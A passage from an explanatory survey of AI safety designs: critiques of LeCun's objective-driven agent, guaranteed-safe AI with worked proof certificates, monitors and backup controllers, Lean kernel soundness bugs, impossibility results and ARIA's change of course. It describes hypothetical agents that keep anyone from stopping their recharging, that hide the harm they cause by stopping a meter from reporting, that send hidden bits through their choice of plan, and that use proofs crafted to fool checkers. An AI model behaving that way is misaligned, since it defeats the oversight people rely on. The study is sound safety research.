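Byrnes also objects to what LeCun would put into the intrinsic cost, such as hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. An agent designed to avoid running out of power has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it recharging. This is an example of what safety researchers call instrumental convergence, in which very different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same things, such as resources and control over its situation. Byrnes argues that deleting those three terms would not be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal like designing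 a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

LeCun's paper also suggests terms for empathy, but so briefly that Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and developers freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. As an illustration, not a forecast, Byrnes says such a network might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the AI. He argues that the frozen network and the critic would both have to score situations far outside their training data, while the agent searches for whatever they score too favourably. He sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar situations, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

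One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost receives the world model's representation, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network's task easier, but people would then have to label representations they can't readily interpret. Another commenter asked why humans don't have the same problem. Byrnes thinks the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but that nobody knows what those lines are. A third commenter was more pessimistic than Byrnes about immutability, because an agent could leave its cost function intact and arrange not to observe the harm it causes. In the town, the agent might choose a plan that stops the hospital's meter from reporting.

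Byrnes makes two claims in the comments, and the second needs more evidence. The first is that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives us strong reason to expect a safe agent. LeCun comes close to conceding this in his admission about guardrails, and the robot experiments are consistent with it. The second is that the 2022 proposal would "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill us. Whether that is true depends on how capable the agent becomes and how the vague terms are specified, and experiments with walls and blocks can't settle it. LeCun's later guardrail of submission to humans at least addresses the concern about control, but a fixed function that recognises submission would be much harder to write than one that limits the speed of an arm holding a knife.

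Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) gives a more mixed assessment. Vendrov thought the design would make an agent easier to oversee because it plans explicitly. If people could interpret the world model's states, they could reject any plan that contained a catastrophe. A commenter expected interpretation to remain extraordinarily hard, though easier than in other designs. In the Wall results, however, the failing plans had predicted endings that looked like success, so even an overseer who could read them perfectly would have approved them. The overseer would also need evidence from outside the world model.

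Vendrov was less optimistic about predicting the agent's behaviour from its parts. LeCun had left both the guardrail terms and the configurator unspecified, and joint training might blur the boundaries between modules, so that the world model influences actions in unintended ways. Vendrov therefore expected safety to depend on extensive testing, as it does for self-driving cars, and on how much power people give the agent. He cited a rule of thumb that each additional nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.99% would multiply it by a hundred. Developers would need to coordinate so that none of them skipped the extra work.

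### Refining guardrails in practice

LeCun expects engineering practice to solve these problems. In the Digital Watch transcript, he says an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner is to blow up, which is very unlikely because engineers have spent decades refining aircraft. He also expects early systems to be about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which would give people time to learn how to make them safe. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries, while AI has few rules. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance already has to pass tests and get official approval, and that chatbots pose little risk of major harm.

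The experiments partly support his expectation. Researchers found the faulty position data on Wall and the missing temperature information in the wax experiment, and they largely fixed both. They could do this because a simulator or an infrared camera showed them what had happened, and because a failed attempt did little harm. If a much more capable agent found a plan that only appeared to respect its guardrails, its developers might not find out until the plan had caused harm.

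## How does guaranteed-safe AI produce a proof?

An objective-driven agent uses the same learned predictions to find and check its plans. Guaranteed-safe AI separates the two jobs. Any AI may propose a battery schedule, or a controller that draws up schedules, but a verifier must check the proposal against a world model and a specification before the town uses it.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts as mathematical functions. They call what is being examined a policy, which is any rule for choosing the next action based on the system's past observations and actions.

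| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Who may build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Past observations and actions | The next action | Anyone, by any method |
| World model | A state and an action | One or more probability distributions over what happens next | Engineers, a learning algorithm, or a language model that writes the model as a program |
| Specification | A policy and a world model | A number from 0 to 1 | People, a learning algorithm, or an AI whose drafts people audit |
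| Verifier | The same policy and world model | A range of values for that number | People write the part that checks proofs; an AI may search for them |

In the town example, the specification's number could be the probability that the hospital keeps its power for the next 24 hours, and the town might require at least 0.9999. A controller passes if the verifier returns a range of 0.99995 to 1, but fails if the range is 0.99 to 1, even though the true probability may be high enough.

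A world model may return several distributions because some things are too hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, since an accurate model of people would amount to a general AI. For example, the model can include every pattern of demand that the cables allow, instead of estimating how many residents will plug in their cars at six o'clock. The verifier then has to establish the property for every pattern, and the controller will probably have to keep a larger reserve.

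Developers can verify a controller once, for every situation in the model, or verify each schedule before the town uses it. A single schedule is usually easier to verify because it covers only one day.

### How formal the parts have to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The ranks for one part are not comparable with those for another.

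| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
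| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
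| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6, concentrating first on likely faults |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a bound on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

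A learned black-box model therefore has a low place on the scale. The models in the Wall experiments would be at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer a world model that people can understand, but any function with the right inputs and outputs meets their formal definition, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. A proof about a black-box model can be as rigorous as one about audited equations, but the model's assumptions are much harder to identify.

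Level 5 for world models uses no model at all. It suits properties of the output itself, such as a rule that no schedule may tell a battery to charge and discharge at once. It can't cover the hospital's supply, which depends on what happens after the schedule takes effect. Developers can mix levels, perhaps using a verified model for the batteries and a weaker one for the residents.

The requirements for the verifier are stricter. The definition allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above.

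### A certificate worked in full

Suppose engineers measure the overload on the hospital's supply line on a scale from 0 to 10. An episode starts at level 1 and ends either safely at 0 or in a blackout at 10. Each minute, the level rises by 1 with probability 1/3 or falls by 1 with probability 2/3. These rules are the world model, with the controller's behaviour built in. The specification requires the chance of a blackout to be at most 0.2% per episode.

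Someone now proposes a certificate, the function V(x) = 2ˣ. When the level rises, V doubles, and when it falls, V halves. From any level x between 1 and 9, the average value of V a minute later is

(1/3) × 2ˣ⁺¹ + (2/3) × 2ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3) × 2ˣ + (1/3) × 2ˣ = 2ˣ.

So V does not rise on average. It starts at 2¹ = 2, and however long the episode lasts, its average over all the ways the episode could go remains 2. Let p be the probability that the level has reached 10. Those cases contribute 1,024p to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero because V is never negative. Therefore

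1,024p ≤ 2, so p ≤ 2/1,024 ≈ 0.2%.

The checker only has to confirm that V has the stated starting and final values, is never negative, and does not rise on average from any of the nine levels in between. Testing would need about 1,500 episodes without a blackout to support the same figure with 95% confidence.

The exact probability is 1/1,023, about half the bound. The bound is loose because it treats V as 0 at the end of every safe episode, when it is actually 1. Using 2ˣ − 1 as the certificate makes the bound exact.

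Neither function shows that an episode ends. Engineers can show this using the level itself, which falls by a third of a step per minute on average, so the average episode lasts no more than three minutes. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes reach-avoid certificates, which combine the two requirements by showing that a system will reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with at least a stated probability.

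If the probability of a rise were 0.4, V would grow by 10% a minute on average and the checker would reject V. This rejection would not prove the controller unsafe. The function 1.5ˣ would pass the check at the new odds and give a valid bound of 2.6%, but that bound is too weak for the specification.

The specification also covers only one episode. If the original line had an independent episode every day, the chance of at least one blackout in a year would be about 30%. A town that wanted a yearly guarantee would have to write one into the specification.

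### Neural certificates

A real grid has many continuous variables, so nobody is likely to guess a suitable V. Developers can instead train a neural network to act as V, penalising it at sample states where V breaks one of the conditions, for example by rising on average. A verifier then looks for violations across the whole region, and developers add any it finds to the training data and repeat the process. In *Safeguarded AI*, her account of the ARIA programme she directs, Ammann explains that this approach is attractive because AI does the hard search while the checker can stay small and trusted.

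Checking a trained network is still much harder than checking 2ˣ. Testing sample states isn't enough, because the conditions could fail between them. One method divides the space of states into cells and calculates bounds for each cell. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a 2025 method based on such a division had been demonstrated only in two dimensions. Logic solvers also scale poorly with the number of variables, and some report violations that don't exist, which lengthens training.

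Other researchers check a random sample and conclude, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region. More samples shrink this region, but there is no guarantee inside it, and the system may still visit it often. The planners in the Wall experiments steered towards states where their models were wrong, and a controller optimised against a certificate could similarly steer towards the region where the guarantee doesn't hold.

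### Which parts people have to trust

The arithmetic is the same no matter who proposed 2ˣ or why, even if it was a dishonest AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. They say a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the system that found it.

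They must also trust the world model and the specification, since the checker takes both as given. If the engineers wrote 1/3 where the true probability was 0.4, the checker would still accept the proof about 2ˣ.

The checker deserves scrutiny as well. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, blocked the attack.

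Comparator did not block the other bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered and Lean's developers fixed six days later. The kernel had failed to check part of certain definitions. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, got past the kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker that had an unrelated bug. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, independently and at random, both would accept about one in a million. That calculation does not apply when someone deliberately looks for a weakness in each checker.

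A proof can also bypass the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiler. When extracting one byte at an impossibly distant position in a piece of text, the logic gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed an extra one, that the compiler can be trusted. The Lean team fixed the disagreement within five days.

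Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) wrote in May, in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. That is true only if the kernel rejects invalid proofs, including ones designed to fool it. Their pipeline translates cryptographic code from the language Rust into Lean before proving anything, so a mistranslation could lead to a correct proof about the wrong program.

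Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped to keep the proof-finding AI away from dangerous knowledge by teaching it only mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. Developers now often use general coding agents, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports better results from Claude Code and Codex than from specialised proof systems. These agents have extensive knowledge of how people attack software, which strengthens the case for checking their proofs with several independent kernels and keeping the agents out of the process that runs the checker.

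### A monitor and a backup

The assumptions behind a proof may stop holding after the system is deployed, for example if a storm damages a cable. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to look for signs that the world model is wrong. Switching the AI off could be dangerous in a moving car or on a power line that supplies a hospital, so they add a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. Ammann describes the deployed system as a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering how they behave together.

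The main controller can then be an unverified neural network. Suppose the monitor hands control to the backup whenever the overload level reaches 4, and the backup keeps control until the level returns to 0. If the level then follows the odds in the worked example, V is 16 at the handover, and the chance of a blackout is at most 16/1,024, or about 1.6%. The argument assumes nothing about the main controller, but it does require the monitor to read the level correctly and the level not to jump past 4 between readings.

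Each level of delay doubles the bound. Handing over at level 2 would reduce it to 0.4%, but the main controller would then run the batteries less of the time.

The certificate has to cover the whole system, not just the backup, and limit how often the main controller gets control back. This is because a main controller that repeatedly drove the level to 4 would cause one handover after another, and after 64 handovers the separate bounds would add up to 100%. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting the AI run for a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves the AI again. The verifier has less to prove when this period is shorter.

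In the example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The car might normally have to obey every traffic rule, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anyone. The weaker assumptions matter because the backup may take over when the main model turns out to be wrong.

### From seL4 to AI-written proofs

The best-known success of formal verification is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). According to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*, the team completed a proof in 2009 that the code meets its formal specification. They later extended the proof to the compiled code and to security properties. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that the original proof also rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

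DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can improve security outside the laboratory, though the proofs covered software components, not the whole helicopter.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly, and its proof runs to roughly 200,000 lines. Zhang and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, with about 7 billion parameters, to write such proofs, and it proved 51.67% of 660 existing seL4 theorems. The previous best result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340. In both cases people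 had already decided which theorems to prove. Zhang and colleagues also gave their model relevant definitions and lemmas from the project, so their test leaves out much of what made the original proof difficult.

Other AI systems have since helped produce whole proofs. With help from Claude, Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker enforces rules about how programs share data. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof for a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude. A comparable proof had taken months by hand.

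de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the result correct. One of the main theorems covers any input smaller than a gigabyte, and states that compressing and then decompressing it returns the original data. That theorem alone would also be true of a program that never compressed anything, so the other proofs about the compression format matter too.

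*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this program. A Claude agent ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the program's own code. The agent did find a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumes to be correct. It also found a way to crash the part of the program that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

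The largest of these software proofs covers xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, using Claude Code to help write about 1.6 million lines of proof. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 21 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the xv6 proof covers how the compiled program runs on a detailed model of the processor, including interrupts and power failures. Still, AI has evidently made very long proofs practical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes an even longer proof in pure mathematics, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

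People still did much of the design for xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework and helped write the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. Their main theorem lists the outputs that certain commands may produce. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of several error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they suggest running xv6 to confirm that it responds. They have not yet proved that one process can't leak data to another.

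The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor. RISC-V International, the body responsible for that processor design, had adopted the model. The town's engineers would themselves have to write much of the equivalent model for its cables, weather and residents.

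## What does a proof about a model say about the world?

The proof about the hospital's supply line limited the chance of a blackout to 0.2% per episode, assuming that the overload level rises with probability 1/3 each minute. Suppose the cable runs hotter than the engineers thought, and the true probability is 1/2. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its assumption is false, so the 0.2% limit no longer applies to the town's line. Rises and falls are now equally likely, so the average level stays at its starting value of 1. If p is the chance that an episode ends at level 10 rather than 0, then 10p = 1, so the real risk is 1/10, about fifty times the proven limit.

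### How errors add up

Engineers never know the true probabilities exactly, so they need to know how much a small error matters. One measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. For the two versions of the supply line, this distance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Suppose the distance between the model and the world is at most ε at every step, whatever state the system is in. We can then imagine running the model beside the world, with their random outcomes paired so that they match as often as possible. As long as the two have matched so far, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. The chance that they separate at some point in T steps is therefore at most Tε. If they never separate, the world has a blackout only when the model has one, so

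P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + Tε.

With a proven risk of 0.01, 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is

0.01 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.11.

Nearly all of this comes from the model's possible errors. For a year of hourly steps, ε would have to be about one in a million to keep the added risk below 1%.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error as if it led to harm, but it covers only errors in predicting the next state. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* lists other sources of error, including observation, memory and the execution of an action, and a full safety claim must allow for each of them.

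Engineers can also put their uncertainty into the model by letting the probability of a rise take any value up to some limit, and even change from minute to minute. The certificate must then pass the check for every probability the model allows.

| Highest probability of a rise that the model allows | Certificate | Proven limit on the risk of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2ˣ − 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.5ˣ − 1 | 0.9% |
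| 1/2 | x | 10% |

The town's specification allows a risk of 0.2%, which the controller meets as long as the probability of a rise is no more than about 0.353. If the true probability is 1/3, engineers would need to watch the line for roughly 1,500 minutes, or 500 episodes, to establish that limit with 95% confidence. Testing the risk directly, by watching for blackouts, would take about 1,500 episodes. The difference is much larger for rarer disasters. If a blackout happened only at level 20, the same 1,500 minutes would support a limit of about five in a million on the risk of a blackout, while direct testing would need around 600,000 episodes to support the same limit.

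But this saving depends on assuming that the probability of a rise is the same at every level. Only about one of those 500 episodes would reach level 9, so the engineers would have almost no direct evidence about how a badly overloaded line behaves. A cable that heats up under load could easily behave differently at that level.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, argues that proofs will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that the onboard software was free of certain faults but proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson and replies to him.

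Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model. She argues that the model has to be sound, meaning that it includes everything the world might do, but doesn't have to be exact. For example, engineers can use a model to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. She adds that engineers can often leave out small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This example shows that a crude model can be useful, but nobody had proved a limit on the model's error, and a missed shot does no harm.

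Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, thinks the world model only moves the problem, because advocates now have to convince him that the model matches reality. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would prefer them to study the possible threats directly. In the comments on Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to claim that people can build sound models and still use them to prove anything useful.

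The table above shows why he might be right. Widening the model makes it more likely to include the real line, but raises the proven limit from 0.1% to 10%. If the model allowed a probability of 0.6, the limit could be no lower than 34%. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model wide enough to include the world can still be narrow enough to prove something useful. The answer will depend on the system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on such models but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites learned models whose abstraction error researchers can measure, which is a step towards knowing ε. But it presents a general agent built on such models as a vision, not a finished system.

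DNA synthesis has become the standard test case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 guaranteed-safe paper, proposed that synthesis machines should run only when given a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he said would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought such a proof would require simulating a whole human body.

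Ammann suggests proving something narrower. A checker would pair each protein encoded by a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. She concedes that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies and is beyond current capabilities. The check would also miss dangers that don't involve a virus entering a cell, such as a gene for a toxin placed in a bacterium.

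Omohundro's answer is more convincing. In the same comments, he says that he and Tegmark never meant machines to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That avoids modelling the human body, but the model must cover physical tampering with the machine. People who rely on the proof must also trust the board's judgement about biology.

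Dickson also asks how anyone knows that the machine in front of them is the one the proof is about. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication together with tamper-resistant hardware, but her 2026 programme thesis still lists this as a problem for further research.

### Starting conditions and large networks

Dickson also objects that a proof needs complete data about the initial state of the world. A model that predicts one exact future would need that, but a proof of a limit can work with a range of starting states. If engineers can tell from the meter on the supply line only that the overload starts at level 3 or below, they use level 3, and the bound from the certificate 2ˣ rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Poor measurements therefore weaken the guarantee without invalidating it. Using a range doesn't help with a variable that nobody thought to include, such as a second building connected to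 the same cable.

The objection about neural networks is easier to settle. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant. Ammann largely agrees about large networks, but guaranteed-safe AI only needs a proof about what the network proposes. If the proposal is a small neural controller, the proof still has to account for its rounding errors.

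Checking only the output can still miss effects on people that the world model omits. The earlier battery example had 27 possible plans. If all of them were acceptable, an AI could use its choice to send nearly five bits of hidden information to someone who knew the code. Ammann proposes writing the task so precisely that only one answer is correct, and requiring a proof of this. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that the time or energy the AI takes to answer could also carry information. The verifier would need a model of those too.

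### Monitoring and narrow domains

Ammann also relies on the runtime monitor and its backup controller to protect against a wrong model. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but says that one would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but it does little to undermine the design, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and somebody should check whether they still hold.

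How much a monitor helps depends on how quickly it can detect the error. Suppose the monitor on the supply line records only rises and falls, and the true probability of a rise is 1/2. It needs about 50 minutes of observations, on average, before the evidence favours 1/2 over the model's 1/3 by 20 to 1. An episode now lasts nine minutes on average, so this takes almost six episodes. The chance of at least one blackout in six episodes is 47%. A sensor that measured the cable's temperature might reveal the problem much sooner.

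*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on language-model agents, found that only runtime monitoring had demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover one step or a few. Short horizons help limit model error, since 24 hourly steps add at most 24ε and the engineers can measure the real state again before the next day begins. But the daily risks still add up over a year. The survey also describes an experiment in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a task being completed safely.

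Ammann would restrict guaranteed-safe AI to domains that are well understood and not chaotic. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and rules out chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Each application would be narrow, but developers could build many.

Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work a version restricted to such domains would cover. Dalrymple has since estimated that tasks with provably unique answers could eventually account for 5% to 12% of GDP, according to the 2026 podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* from The Cognitive Revolution. That would be a large industry, but most uses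 of AI would still lack a proof.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers from 2026 prove limits on verification that would remain even if the world model were perfect. The most detailed is *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and must decide which may run. A program must never open a certain safe.

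If a program searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds one, the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could identify every puzzle without a solution, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

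The gatekeeper can, however, confirm that any unsafe program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe. Two other rules require that a program's published output not depend on a secret and that the program eventually answer every request. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each of these rules, no procedure can confirm every compliant program and none can confirm every violation.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound gatekeeper will never certify. The program looks for its own safety certificate and opens the safe only if it finds one. If the gatekeeper certified the program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. A sound gatekeeper therefore never certifies it, and the program never acts. The program is about as long as the gatekeeper's rules. A hostile AI that used this construction would only get a harmless program rejected. The theorem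 gives it no way to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper that admits only what it can prove safe.

A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that always gives the right answer can't be much faster than this in the worst case. A much faster verifier must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer, and guaranteed-safe AI can accept a verifier that declines.

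A verifier that can't certify every safe program can still certify some of them. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work whenever some checkable set contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. The town could require battery schedules to be tables with 24 entries, one for each hour. Such a table has no loops and can't contain a hidden search for prime numbers, so a verifier can check it hour by hour. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, already works this way. It admits programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

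To test how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them for safety without error, but settled only 42.6% of the cases he had labelled for confidentiality. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test caught every program known to be unsafe. An AI could defeat that test by writing a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129, which is a good reason to ask for a proof.

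*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims more than it proves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a formal system could prove, for some large number n, that a particular record of an AI's behaviour complies with a policy and has complexity above n. A program shorter than n could then search the system's proofs until it found such a proof, and print the record. The record's complexity would therefore be below n, which is a contradiction. So for large n, the system can't prove both statements about the same record.

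Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that a record complies, not that it is complex. For example, if a policy requires an output to begin with 0, half of all possible outputs comply, and many of those are as complex as a string of their length can be. A verifier can still certify each one by reading its first digit. Hasan's practical recommendation that each output come with its own proof is sensible, and guaranteed-safe AI proposes the same for individual plans.

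The other results have a similar scope. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. The theorem does not cover a verifier that gives up completeness by rejecting some safe systems. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan show that, under strict definitions, a system can't both be known never to make a false claim and match or exceed human ability on every problem. A battery verifier does not have to match people on every problem, so this result does not rule one out. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. These results do count against a general procedure for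 certifying AI in open-ended use, so nobody should promise one.

### How ARIA changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million and Dalrymple as its first director, set out to test these ideas on real systems. Its original technical aim, set out in an early 2024 thesis, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. The political aim was to use this demonstration to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper that checks its outputs.

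The technical plan changed first. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled a funding round for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. The funded teams would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's modelling and proof tools. But each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought general models would soon acquire most of these skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to developing the tools, which are meant to help AI agents write formal models and proofs and help people check them.

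ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and AI is enabling more people to carry out skilled attacks. He also said that software projects produce results sooner, which matters if AI is going to change society quickly.

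The politics had also changed. The original applications were meant to show a safer way to offer powerful AI to the public than a general chat service. Ammann's programme page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI that can be used for good or harm might not become openly available. Her May 2026 thesis, published after she succeeded Dalrymple as director, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by using AI to build secure software.

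ARIA moved the £18 million because AI improved faster than expected, and it gave up on the gatekeeper consensus because governments seemed unlikely to agree. None of its reasons was that the proofs had failed. The new direction also postpones the answer to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, because software is the domain where a formal model can come closest to the thing it describes. A verified firewall would be little evidence that anyone can model a power grid. Existing projects on physical systems can finish their first phase, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy and transport. Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that many projects, funded by ARIA and others, should serve as tests. The cancelled call would have funded more such projects.

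Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, has changed his mind about much more than its applications. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he still defends containment as engineering. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use inside a suitable vessel, and would let out only proven products, such as software or small neural networks that do one job. But he no longer expects countries to agree to slow down and use AI only in this way. The programme notes say he blames China's effort to overcome its dependence on foreign chip-making technology. He still thinks countries could agree to restrict misuse.

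He now expects there to be many rogue and many well-meaning AI systems, and wants proofs to help the well-meaning ones cooperate against the rogue ones. He puts the chance of catastrophe from AI below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, largely because recent models have given what he considers wise answers to his questions. He says this evidence is so personal that he "can't even transfer" it to anyone else, so it gives others little reason to share his confidence.

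His new plan also has a limit that Ammann accepted in her reply to Hatfield-Dodds. One AI could prove to another that a program it wrote has some property, but nobody knows how to prove that the large network that wrote the program has good intentions.

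## How does a Scientist AI predict without pursuing goals?

Bengio's group wants to train a network that has no intentions, rather than prove that a network has good intentions. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, with a technical team of over 15 researchers, to develop the idea.

### Which parts of agency the design removes

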